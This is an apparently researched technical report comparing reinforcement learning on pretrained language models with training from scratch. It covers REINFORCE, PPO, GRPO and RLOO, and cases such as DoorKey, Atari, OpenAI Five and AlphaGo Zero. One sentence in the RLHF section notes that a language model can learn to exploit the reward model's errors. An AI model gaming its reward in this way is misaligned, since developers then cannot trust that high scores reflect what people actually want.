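# Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model compared with reinforcement learning from scratch

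## Two starting points for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Each attempt receives a score, and a learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely the next time. In most modern work the program is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights need starting values before the first trial. Researchers traditionally chose these at random, which gives a blank agent, a learner with no prior training. Since 2019 researchers have also started from language models, networks that have already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the second approach, treats starting from a language model as one of the basic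 differences from classical reinforcement learning. ChatGPT was trained with the second approach, as were later "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

Reinforcement learning can use the same learning rule whether it starts from a pretrained language model or from scratch, but the training runs look very different. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### The loop of situation, action and reward

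The example here is DoorKey, a small grid world that researchers use as a test task. A wall with a locked door splits the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the room with the key and has to reach a goal square in the other room. Grid worlds in this family have seven actions, which *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) lists as turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. The agent cannot see behind walls or closed doors.

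At each time step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and here a neural network computes it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the end of the episode. The return is the total reward over a rollout. Many set-ups multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that an earlier reward counts for more than the same reward later. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

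*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DoorKey as a task that rewards the agent only for reaching the goal, not for picking up the key or unlocking the door. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps receives 1 − 0.9 · t / t_max, where t_max is the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 receives 0.82, and one that never arrives receives 0. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that picking up the key works only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of it, and that opening the door works in only one state, where the agent holds the key and the door is directly ahead. These actions have no effect in other states, so an agent that acts at random gets almost no sign that they matter.

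### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of learning rules that still sits underneath most reinforcement learning on language models. When one return R arrives at the end of each rollout, the change to the weights is

Δ(weights) = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took at step t. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The baseline b is a reference level, for instance the average return of recent rollouts. If a rollout's return is above the baseline, every action in it becomes more likely, and if it is below, every action becomes less likely. This method assigns credit crudely,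 because a pointless turn on the way to the goal gets the same coefficient as picking up the key, and only averaging over many rollouts separates the two.

The rule comes from differentiating the expected return, which is the sum over all possible rollouts τ of probability times return, Σ p(τ) R(τ). Since ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, the gradient is Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇ log p(τ). The log-probability of a rollout splits into terms for the agent's choices and terms for the environment's behaviour, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on the weights. The agent can therefore improve without a model of how keys and doors work. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. Subtracting a baseline from the return does not change the average direction and can make individual updates much less noisy.

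The factor p(τ) matters most for what follows because it weights each rollout in the gradient by how probable that rollout already is. The program estimates the sum from a finite sample, so REINFORCE can reinforce only what the agent has sampled. Suppose that a thousand rollouts in DoorKey all end without reaching the goal. Every return is 0 and so is the average, so every update is 0 too. Williams states the assumption that the search comes from randomness in the learner's own behaviour.

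In a single yes-or-no choice where "yes" always earns 1 and "no" always earns 0, the speed of learning depends on p, the current probability of "yes". For the simplest logistic unit in Williams's paper, with no baseline, the average step is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.16 at p = 0.2 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so learning starts about 160 times more slowly at the lower probability.

The agent uses the same weights across situations, so reinforcing one action can also raise the probability of similar actions it has never tried. Penalizing a sampled action shifts probability to the alternatives but doesn't indicate which one is right. PPO and GRPO, later relatives of REINFORCE that are common in language-model training, still learn from sampled rollouts.

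### What happens before the first reward

Pretraining uses a different signal. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next. The gradient has the same ∇ log form as in REINFORCE, but the text supplies the right answer at every position. The p(τ) problem does not arise because the network never has to find the right token by chance.

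This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In a university lecture, *“Modern” RL for LMs*, Ivison (2025) shows a base model's reply to "What is 2+2?". The model continues with similar questions, including "What is 2+2+2?", before working through them, starting with 2 + 2 = 4. After further training, it replies only "2 + 2 equals 4." The base model could already produce the correct sum, so what changed with further training was that a direct answer became the likely response.

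That further training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the answer tokens. According to Lambert's survey of training recipes, this stage used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT followed, and about a million for Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe.

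Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the next step in the classic recipe. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward is an estimate of human judgement, the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

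Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives two examples. In one, the model must add up all primes below 20, and the program compares its final answer with 77. In the other, the model must write a Python function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs the function against a few unit tests. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, takes gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeats this on the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. Tülu 3 used this stage as a small finishing step on about 10,000 prompts, while DeepSeek R1 made it the central part of its training.

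Laboratories now order and repeat these stages in many ways. Some train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. This report therefore uses "starting model" for the network when reinforcement learning begins, whether it is randomly initialized, pretrained, or pretrained and fine-tuned. The "prior" is what the starting model is likely to do before it receives any reward.

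### Text generation as a decision problem

Ivison's lecture describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. A full answer is an episode, and the reward usually comes at the end, much as in DoorKey. The environment does almost nothing, since the next state is just the old text with the new token added. A language model already outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it is already a policy as defined above, and REINFORCE applies to it unchanged. Lambert also describes a coarser formulation, in which the whole answer counts as a single action. For plain REINFORCE with one reward per answer, the two formulations give the same update, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

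The language model has far more possible action sequences, though. Twenty steps with seven possible actions each give about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences, while twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 give about 10⁹⁰. A network that chose uniformly among tokens would practically never write a given correct sentence, so REINFORCE would have almost no reward to learn from. Pretraining concentrates the probability on a tiny fraction of these sequences, most of them fluent.

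A language model can also act in a world outside the text. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) built a text version of a grid world from the same family as DoorKey. The agent reads its goal and a description of what is in view, such as a box "2 steps left and 1 step forward". The program computes the probability that the language model gives to each of six commands, including "pick up" and "toggle", and normalises the results into a policy. The commands therefore have unequal probabilities before the agent takes its first step, reflecting how people use the words.

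### KL divergence and pass@k

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q it is the sum over all actions x of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)), which is zero when the two agree exactly. Take a state with two options, "pick up" and "anything else", and natural logarithms:

- If Q gives them 0.5 and 0.5 and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37.
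- If Q gives them 0.001 and 0.999 and training ends at the same 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 5.9.

The final behaviour is the same, but the second policy has moved sixteen times as far by this measure, because the action it now favours used to be rare. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Many recent runs on verifiable rewards omit this penalty.

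The other measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

- With p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5% and pass@100 is about 99.4%.
- With p = 0, pass@k is 0 however large k becomes.

Averaged over a set of problems, a model can be more reliable than another on a single try and still solve fewer problems given many tries. On a test with two problems, a model that solves each of them 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of about 99%. A model that solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other has a pass@1 of 45% but a pass@100 of 50%. Judging what training has done therefore requires both numbers.

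### Changing only the starting weights

A game-playing agent and a chatbot differ in more than pretraining. Lambert's comparison of the two settings lists several other differences: where the reward comes from, whether the environment has its own dynamics, what counts as an action, how many steps an episode lasts, and whether later rewards count for less. Any of these could account for a difference in how training goes. A cleaner comparison keeps the algorithm and the task the same and changes only the starting weights. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao's claim that priors matter more than algorithms is best interpreted with this kind of comparison in mind.

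Carta and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of the two starting points. They used PPO to train Flan-T5 on a mixture of navigation and object-handling tasks. Flan-T5 is a language model with 780 million parameters, small by present standards, and its training data had included instruction-following text. The pretrained agent reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps, while the same network without pretraining was still under 0.2 after 1.5 million.

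That headline comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because the blank version kept the pretrained word embeddings (the layer that turns tokens into numbers) and chose actions through a new output layer instead of the model's word probabilities. A smaller experiment, on one navigation task with two random seeds, varied the weights and the output layer separately. A network with random weights that acted through word probabilities failed to learn in the time allowed. A pretrained network with a new action layer learned, but it needed about 250,000 steps to outperform the blank networks. Much of the early advantage therefore seems to have depended on the agent acting through words it had already learned to use. Model size also mattered, since pretraining appeared to help little in an 80-million-parameter version.

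The mixture also included unlocking a door, which required the agent to find the key of the matching colour and discover that the command "toggle" opened it. Even the pretrained agent had found no robust way to do this after 1.5 million steps.

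## What learning from scratch costs and when it succeeds

The agent that had trouble with the locked door in Carta and colleagues' grid world had already learned from text how people write about keys and doors. An agent trained from scratch starts without that knowledge. It has to learn which patterns in its input are objects, which of its actions have any effect, what earns a reward and how to get there. Reward is its only feedback on all of this, so a failed attempt doesn't show which part went wrong.

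### Thirty correct choices in a row

Suppose a task has 30 yes-or-no choices and rewards the agent only if all of them are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2³⁰, or about once in a billion attempts. At one attempt per second, its first success would take 34 years on average. Until then, REINFORCE would leave the weights unchanged, as in DoorKey. Each extra choice doubles the expected time. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) gives the general rule that if the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, the time a random agent needs to find it grows exponentially with N.

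But the figure of a billion depends heavily on the task's setup. If the agent earns a reward after each correct choice and keeps what worked, it needs about two tries per choice, or 60 in total. With a reward after every tenth choice, it needs about 1,000 attempts per block of ten, or 3,000 in total. Starting partway through also helps, since an agent with only the last five choices left succeeds on average once in 32 random attempts.

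A better starting policy has a similar effect without any change to the task. An agent that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, instead of 50%, gets all 30 right about once in 24 attempts. Pretraining can provide such a policy. An agent trained from scratch starts without one, so its developers have to make the reward easier to reach in some other way.

### Atari games and Montezuma's Revenge

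The first large successes came in games that often award points. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), trained networks from scratch on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s and 1980s. The agent received the video picture, the score and a set of joystick actions to choose from, but no information about what each action did.

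Unlike the policies described so far, their deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates for each action the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent took that action and then played as well as possible. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Training compares each estimate with the sum of the reward received and the network's estimate for the next state, then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. When an action scores points, its estimate rises, then the estimate for the action before it rises, and so on backwards.

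Mnih and colleagues measured performance in each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games, using the same network design and training settings for every game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball could destroy bricks from behind. The network's convolutional layers built in a useful assumption, that nearby pixels belong together, but the agent learned everything specific to a game from the score.

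The same method failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game whose first level has 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to score the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

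Random actions in this game earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. A purely random player would therefore find the key at most a few hundred times in a run of that length, and DQN acts at random only part of the time. A3C, a policy-gradient method, also consistently scored 0 after 200 million frames in a run described in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The trained agent tended to choose actions that killed it almost at once. The game does not deduct points for losing a life, so an agent that had never scored received no training signal to avoid dying.

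Researchers eventually made progress by changing the odds in the ways that the 30-choice example suggests:

- **Extra rewards for places.** When the same researchers rewarded A3C for reaching locations that they had picked out by hand, the agent consistently got out of the first room.
- **Extra rewards for novelty.** *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which needs no human map of the game. After 50 million frames the agent had seen 15 rooms, against two for an agent without the bonus.
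- **Later starting points.** Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, began training from positions that human players had reached, and improved substantially on earlier results.
- **More attempts.** *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) cites a system called Ape-X that got past the near-zero scores of DQN with 22 billion frames, or nearly 12 years of continuous play.

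Reinforcement learning from scratch can succeed even when rewards are sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge. A human player can largely work out what to do in that game by looking at the screen, but agents starting from scratch needed years of research on exploration to do well. DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, which beat the human baseline on the hardest Atari games. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), passed the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge. It returns to places it has already reached and explores from there, so it does not have to repeat the whole sequence of actions by luck.

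### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 looks much harder than any Atari game. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map that each side sees only partly. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count roughly 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, each with between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions. Their agent, OpenAI Five, was a network whose 159 million weights started at random values. OpenAI trained it with PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that the agents used neither human games nor a search algorithm.

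The agent gained its experience through self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Self-play avoids the worst of the exploration problem because when two beginners play each other, one of them usually wins. The agent only has to play slightly better than random to earn its first rewards, and its opponent improves along with it.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years per day, which is around half a billion matches at 45 minutes each. Berner and colleagues estimate that training took 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins came when the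 human team abandoned the game.

Some of that computation went into development. The team kept changing the network and the game version, and it carried over the trained weights each time because restarting would have been too expensive. Afterwards the researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights on the finished design. Rerun needed two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Reusing weights had saved time during development, but the original agent levelled off below Rerun's strength.

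OpenAI Five's designers also built a good deal of knowledge into the set-up. The reward gave credit for winning and for intermediate events, such as collecting resources and characters dying, and Berner and colleagues say these signals were important for successful training. The agent received about 16,000 values from the game engine at each step, so it did not have to learn to interpret images. Hand-written scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items. The agent also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI Five therefore shows what PPO can learn from random weights when people have already done part of the work on perception, reward and long-term planning.

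### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The strongest case for learning from scratch comes from Go, because researchers first used human knowledge and then dropped it. In DeepMind's original AlphaGo, one network learned to predict human experts' moves through supervised learning, then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from a given position. A version of this program beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

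Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and completely random play. In each position, a search procedure uses the rules of Go to explore 1,600 simulated continuations. The network guides the search by giving every move a probability p and by estimating v, the likely result. The search then produces its own move probabilities π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. At the end of the game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

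(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second makes it imitate the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The learning signal is also much richer than REINFORCE's single return per game, because AlphaGo Zero gets a target for every move in every position.

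After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older version. Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to two more board games.

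How much of the gain came from leaving out human games is harder to determine, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design separately, each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm but began with supervised learning on human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 and was rated 327 Elo points higher. This difference can't be attributed to the human games alone, since Master also used hand-designed input features and simulation rules.

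Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The experiment compared self-play with imitation alone, so it does not show how the same network would have done with imitation followed by self-play. The results do show that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, and that a program trained without them could beat every program that had used them.

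Starting from scratch also changed what AlphaGo Zero learned and when. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later favored variations new to professionals. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

Several properties of Go made this possible. The program had the exact rules, so it could look ahead without error. This mattered a great deal, since the network rated only 3,055 without search. Games could be simulated quickly, and the three-day run produced about 19 per second. Every game ended with a winner that a simple program could identify. Self-play also supplied an equally strong opponent at every stage, which kept the results uncertain. A player that always wins or always loses gets the same return every time, so it has no differences in return to learn from.

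### AlphaStar and the value of human games

StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and command an army, shares some of these properties. It has a simulator, a winner and opponents for self-play. But players cannot see the whole map, and each decision has about 10²⁶ options. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaStar. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar does not search ahead.

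Vinyals and colleagues explain why self-play alone works poorly here. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so training discourages it from building aircraft. To discover that an air strategy is good, the agent would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps before it saw any benefit. The 30-choice problem therefore arises even though every game has a winner. Self-play provides opponents of the right strength, but they use only the strategies that training has already found.

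AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept its policy close to the imitating one. The agent also received extra rewards, some of the time, for following build orders and other strategic statistics that the researchers had sampled from human games. To see what each of these contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system:

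| Use of human games | Elo in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" bot has 418, so the agent without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy added only 84 points. Also using human data to keep the agent close to human play added another 380. The human games helped as a starting point, and they continued to help during training by keeping the agent's strategies varied.

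These runs used one map, one match-up and at most 10¹⁰ steps. Each learner processed 50,000 steps per second in full training, so 10¹⁰ steps would take a little over two days, while the final agents trained for 44 days. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second over 45,000 years of play, which gave it about 10¹³ decisions to learn from, roughly a thousand times the limit on these runs. The ablation is good evidence that an agent starting from scratch learns StarCraft far more slowly, but not that it would never learn the game.

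Dota 2 is also a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five had hard-coded rules for buying items, while AlphaStar used statistics from human games for similar decisions, such as the order of buildings. In both projects, people supplied some of the long-range strategy, which is the part random exploration is least likely to find.

### What computer work and conversation lack

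Reinforcement learning can do without human data only where the environment can replace what that data provided. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and its success can be read as a sign that human data is useful only until researchers learn how to do without it. David Silver and Richard Sutton have since argued more broadly for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, but their argument supports starting from scratch only under the same condition. Berner and colleagues expect their method to work in games between two opposing teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. OpenAI warned that the amount of experience required can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

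Ordinary computer work meets few of these conditions. An agent might have to find a suitable flight, book it and add it to a calendar. Random clicks and keystrokes will almost never complete that task, and there is no opponent whose mistakes make early success easy. The agent also cannot speed up real websites or undo a payment to try again. Copies of websites can help with these last two problems. Gwern's *‘RL scaling’ directory* lists a 2025 article by Metz about start-ups that build replicas of Amazon and Gmail for training agents. A replica makes practice cheaper and safer, but someone still has to define success, and an agent starting from scratch still has to succeed a first time.

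Programming comes closer, because a computer can run code in parallel with little compute and tests can check it exactly. But an untrained agent has no first success to learn from, because random tokens practically never form a function that passes the tests. People could write a long series of easier problems, starting with programs of only a few tokens. But they would have to design each step, whereas in Go every improvement in the player also produces a better opponent.

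Conversation is the least suitable of these tasks for learning from scratch. It has no winner, and no set of rules determines which reply is best. People can judge replies, but not the millions a day that self-play allows. Two untrained agents could practise with each other and be rewarded whenever one understood the other, but they might settle on any code that worked, because the reward would not favour English. Unlike winning moves in Go, which the rules determine, the meanings of English words depend on how people use them, so an agent can learn them only from people or from what people have written.

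## How PPO works and why it behaves differently on a pretrained model

OpenAI Five, InstructGPT and the grid-world agent of Carta and colleagues all learned with PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, with agents that began by acting randomly. Most of PPO's parts address problems that are worst for an agent that starts from scratch: one bad update can ruin the policy, returns are noisy, and the agent can stop exploring too early. These problems are much milder for a pretrained language model that writes short answers, so researchers have been able to remove parts of PPO for language models, although some have recently restored parts of it for long tasks.

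### The probability ratio and the clip

REINFORCE uses a batch of rollouts for one update and then discards it, because its formula holds only for rollouts produced by the current policy. Using the same batch for several updates would reduce the number of rollouts needed, which matters when an agent trained from scratch needs millions of them. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with a plain policy gradient often changes the policy far too much. The agent then collects its next rollouts with the worse policy, so the damage can last.

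PPO therefore keeps a record of the policy that collected the rollouts and measures how far each action's probability has moved since then:

ratioₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means that the action has become 10% more likely. PPO multiplies the ratio by the advantage Aₜ, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's average from that state. In REINFORCE, the difference R − b played this role. PPO then maximizes the average, over all sampled actions, of

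min( ratioₜ · Aₜ , clip(ratioₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. As its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, the objective rises from 2 to 2.4. Beyond 1.2 the objective stays at 2.4, so the gradient for that action is zero and no longer pushes its probability up. An action with a negative advantage loses its gradient in the same way once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the first action's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the unclipped value is 1.0 and the clipped value is 1.6. PPO uses the smaller, unclipped value, whose gradient pushes the probability back up.

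Clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability ratio above 1.2, but updates for other actions can still push it above 1.2 because all actions share the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores from 0 for the starting random policy to 1 for the best result. The average score was 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty gave at most 0.74. With neither the clip nor the penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the agent ended up far worse than the starting policy.

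### The value network, lambda and the entropy bonus

To assign credit less crudely than REINFORCE, PPO uses a value network, also called a critic, which estimates the average return V(s) that the agent will get from state s onwards. Suppose that in DoorKey it estimates 0.1 before the agent has the key, 0.4 once it holds the key and 0.7 once the door is open. After each step, PPO compares the new estimate with the old one:

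δₜ = rewardₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the discount factor γ is 1, picking up the key and opening the door each give δ = 0.3. A pointless turn leaves the estimate unchanged, so δ is 0. PPO can therefore credit the key pickup directly.

This works only if the estimates are good. A blank agent's value network is as untrained as its policy, and until the first reward arrives it has nothing to learn from except zeros. PPO usually calculates advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which lets the developer choose how far to trust the value network:

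Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is δₜ, which has little noise but includes any error in the value network. At λ = 1, if γ is also 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), the actual return minus a baseline. This estimate has no systematic error, but it includes all the randomness in the rest of the rollout.

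Intermediate values of λ reduce one problem but worsen the other, and the balance depends on the length of the task. With λ = 0.95, the last δ of a rollout has a weight of 0.36 for an action 20 steps earlier but only 0.006 for one 100 steps earlier. In a long task, the outcome therefore affects the training signal for early actions almost entirely through the value network.

PPO can also include an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. Without it, an agent trained from scratch that finds one small reward may put nearly all its probability on the actions that led there and never find anything better. The bonus is riskier for a pretrained language model, because most ways of spreading probability over tens of thousands of tokens produce nonsense.

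Each round of PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies of the environment at once. The program then computes the advantages, updates the policy and the value network in small batches over several passes through the data, and discards the data before the next round.

### How the clip treats rare actions

The clip limits the relative change in an action's probability, so an unlikely action needs many more updates to become likely than one that already has a substantial probability. If the clip were a strict cap, one update could multiply an action's probability by at most 1.2. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each one 0.00002. Raising one of them to 0.5 is a 25,000-fold increase, which would take about 56 rewarded updates (ln 25,000 / ln 1.2). A token that starts at 0.3 would reach 0.5 in about 3.

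Sampling takes even more work than the updates. If each update needs one fresh sample of the token, the first update takes 50,000 attempts on average and the whole series takes about 300,000. Starting from a probability of 0.3, the whole series takes about 8 attempts.

Under PPO's clip, one update can add 0.06 to a probability of 0.3 but only 0.000004 to a probability of 0.00002. An action already at 0.9 can reach a probability of 1 before the clip applies. Training can therefore make a model's most probable tokens more dominant while rare alternatives barely rise, even when those alternatives earn rewards.

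DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, addresses this asymmetry by raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8. In the example, this reduces the number of updates from about 56 to about 41. The higher limit helps rare tokens that the model occasionally samples, but not tokens that never appear in a rollout.

### Taking PPO apart

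*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of PPO a pretrained model still needs. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for problems with as many actions as a vocabulary has words, but the paper points out that those studies started from random or weak networks. The researchers started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them on human preferences about summaries and chat replies.

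After the first token of a reply, the fine-tuned Llama model gave about 60% of its probability to the single most likely next token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. An even distribution would give any 16 tokens a total of 0.05%. So although the model nominally chooses among 32,000 actions at each step, most of the probability falls on a few of them, which makes the extreme updates that PPO guards against much less likely.

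The clip mattered little in these runs. It was active less than 5% of the time, and switching it off did no harm. Pretraining is only part of the reason, because the runs also took just two gradient steps on each batch and used a low learning rate, so the policy had little opportunity to move away from the copy that had generated the answers.

They compared λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. At λ = 1, the best setting, the value network serves only as a baseline and no longer passes information about the outcome back to earlier tokens. Text generation has an advantage here that is unrelated to pretraining, because the environment adds no randomness of its own, unlike a Dota 2 match, where an opponent makes its own choices.

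The researchers then removed PPO's parts altogether. A plain policy gradient keeps the value network as a baseline but uses λ = 1 and drops the ratio and the clip. REINFORCE goes further and treats the whole reply as one action, with a running average of past rewards as its baseline. GPT-4 judged how often each model's replies were better than reference replies:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
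|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that the plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, but the differences in their results table are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points. The largest gap calls for some caution because the PPO-trained model's replies in that setting averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient and 47 for REINFORCE, and the judge's instructions were to choose the more helpful reply. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap. The experiment is strong evidence that simple methods are enough for short replies from a good starting model, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse.

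### RLOO and GRPO

An algorithm without a value network needs another baseline. A running average of rewards works but ignores how hard each prompt is, so a mediocre answer to an easy question can score above the baseline. Two methods account for difficulty by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers:

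Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of the other K − 1 rewards

GRPO uses the average of the whole group, μ, and in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question and only one is right, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33. In GRPO, subtracting the mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives 1.73 and −0.58. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) notes that before this division the two methods differ only by a constant factor of (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of answers, so the factor here is three quarters. The division gives extra weight to prompts where success or failure is rare. If only one answer in eight is right, its GRPO advantage rises to 2.65.

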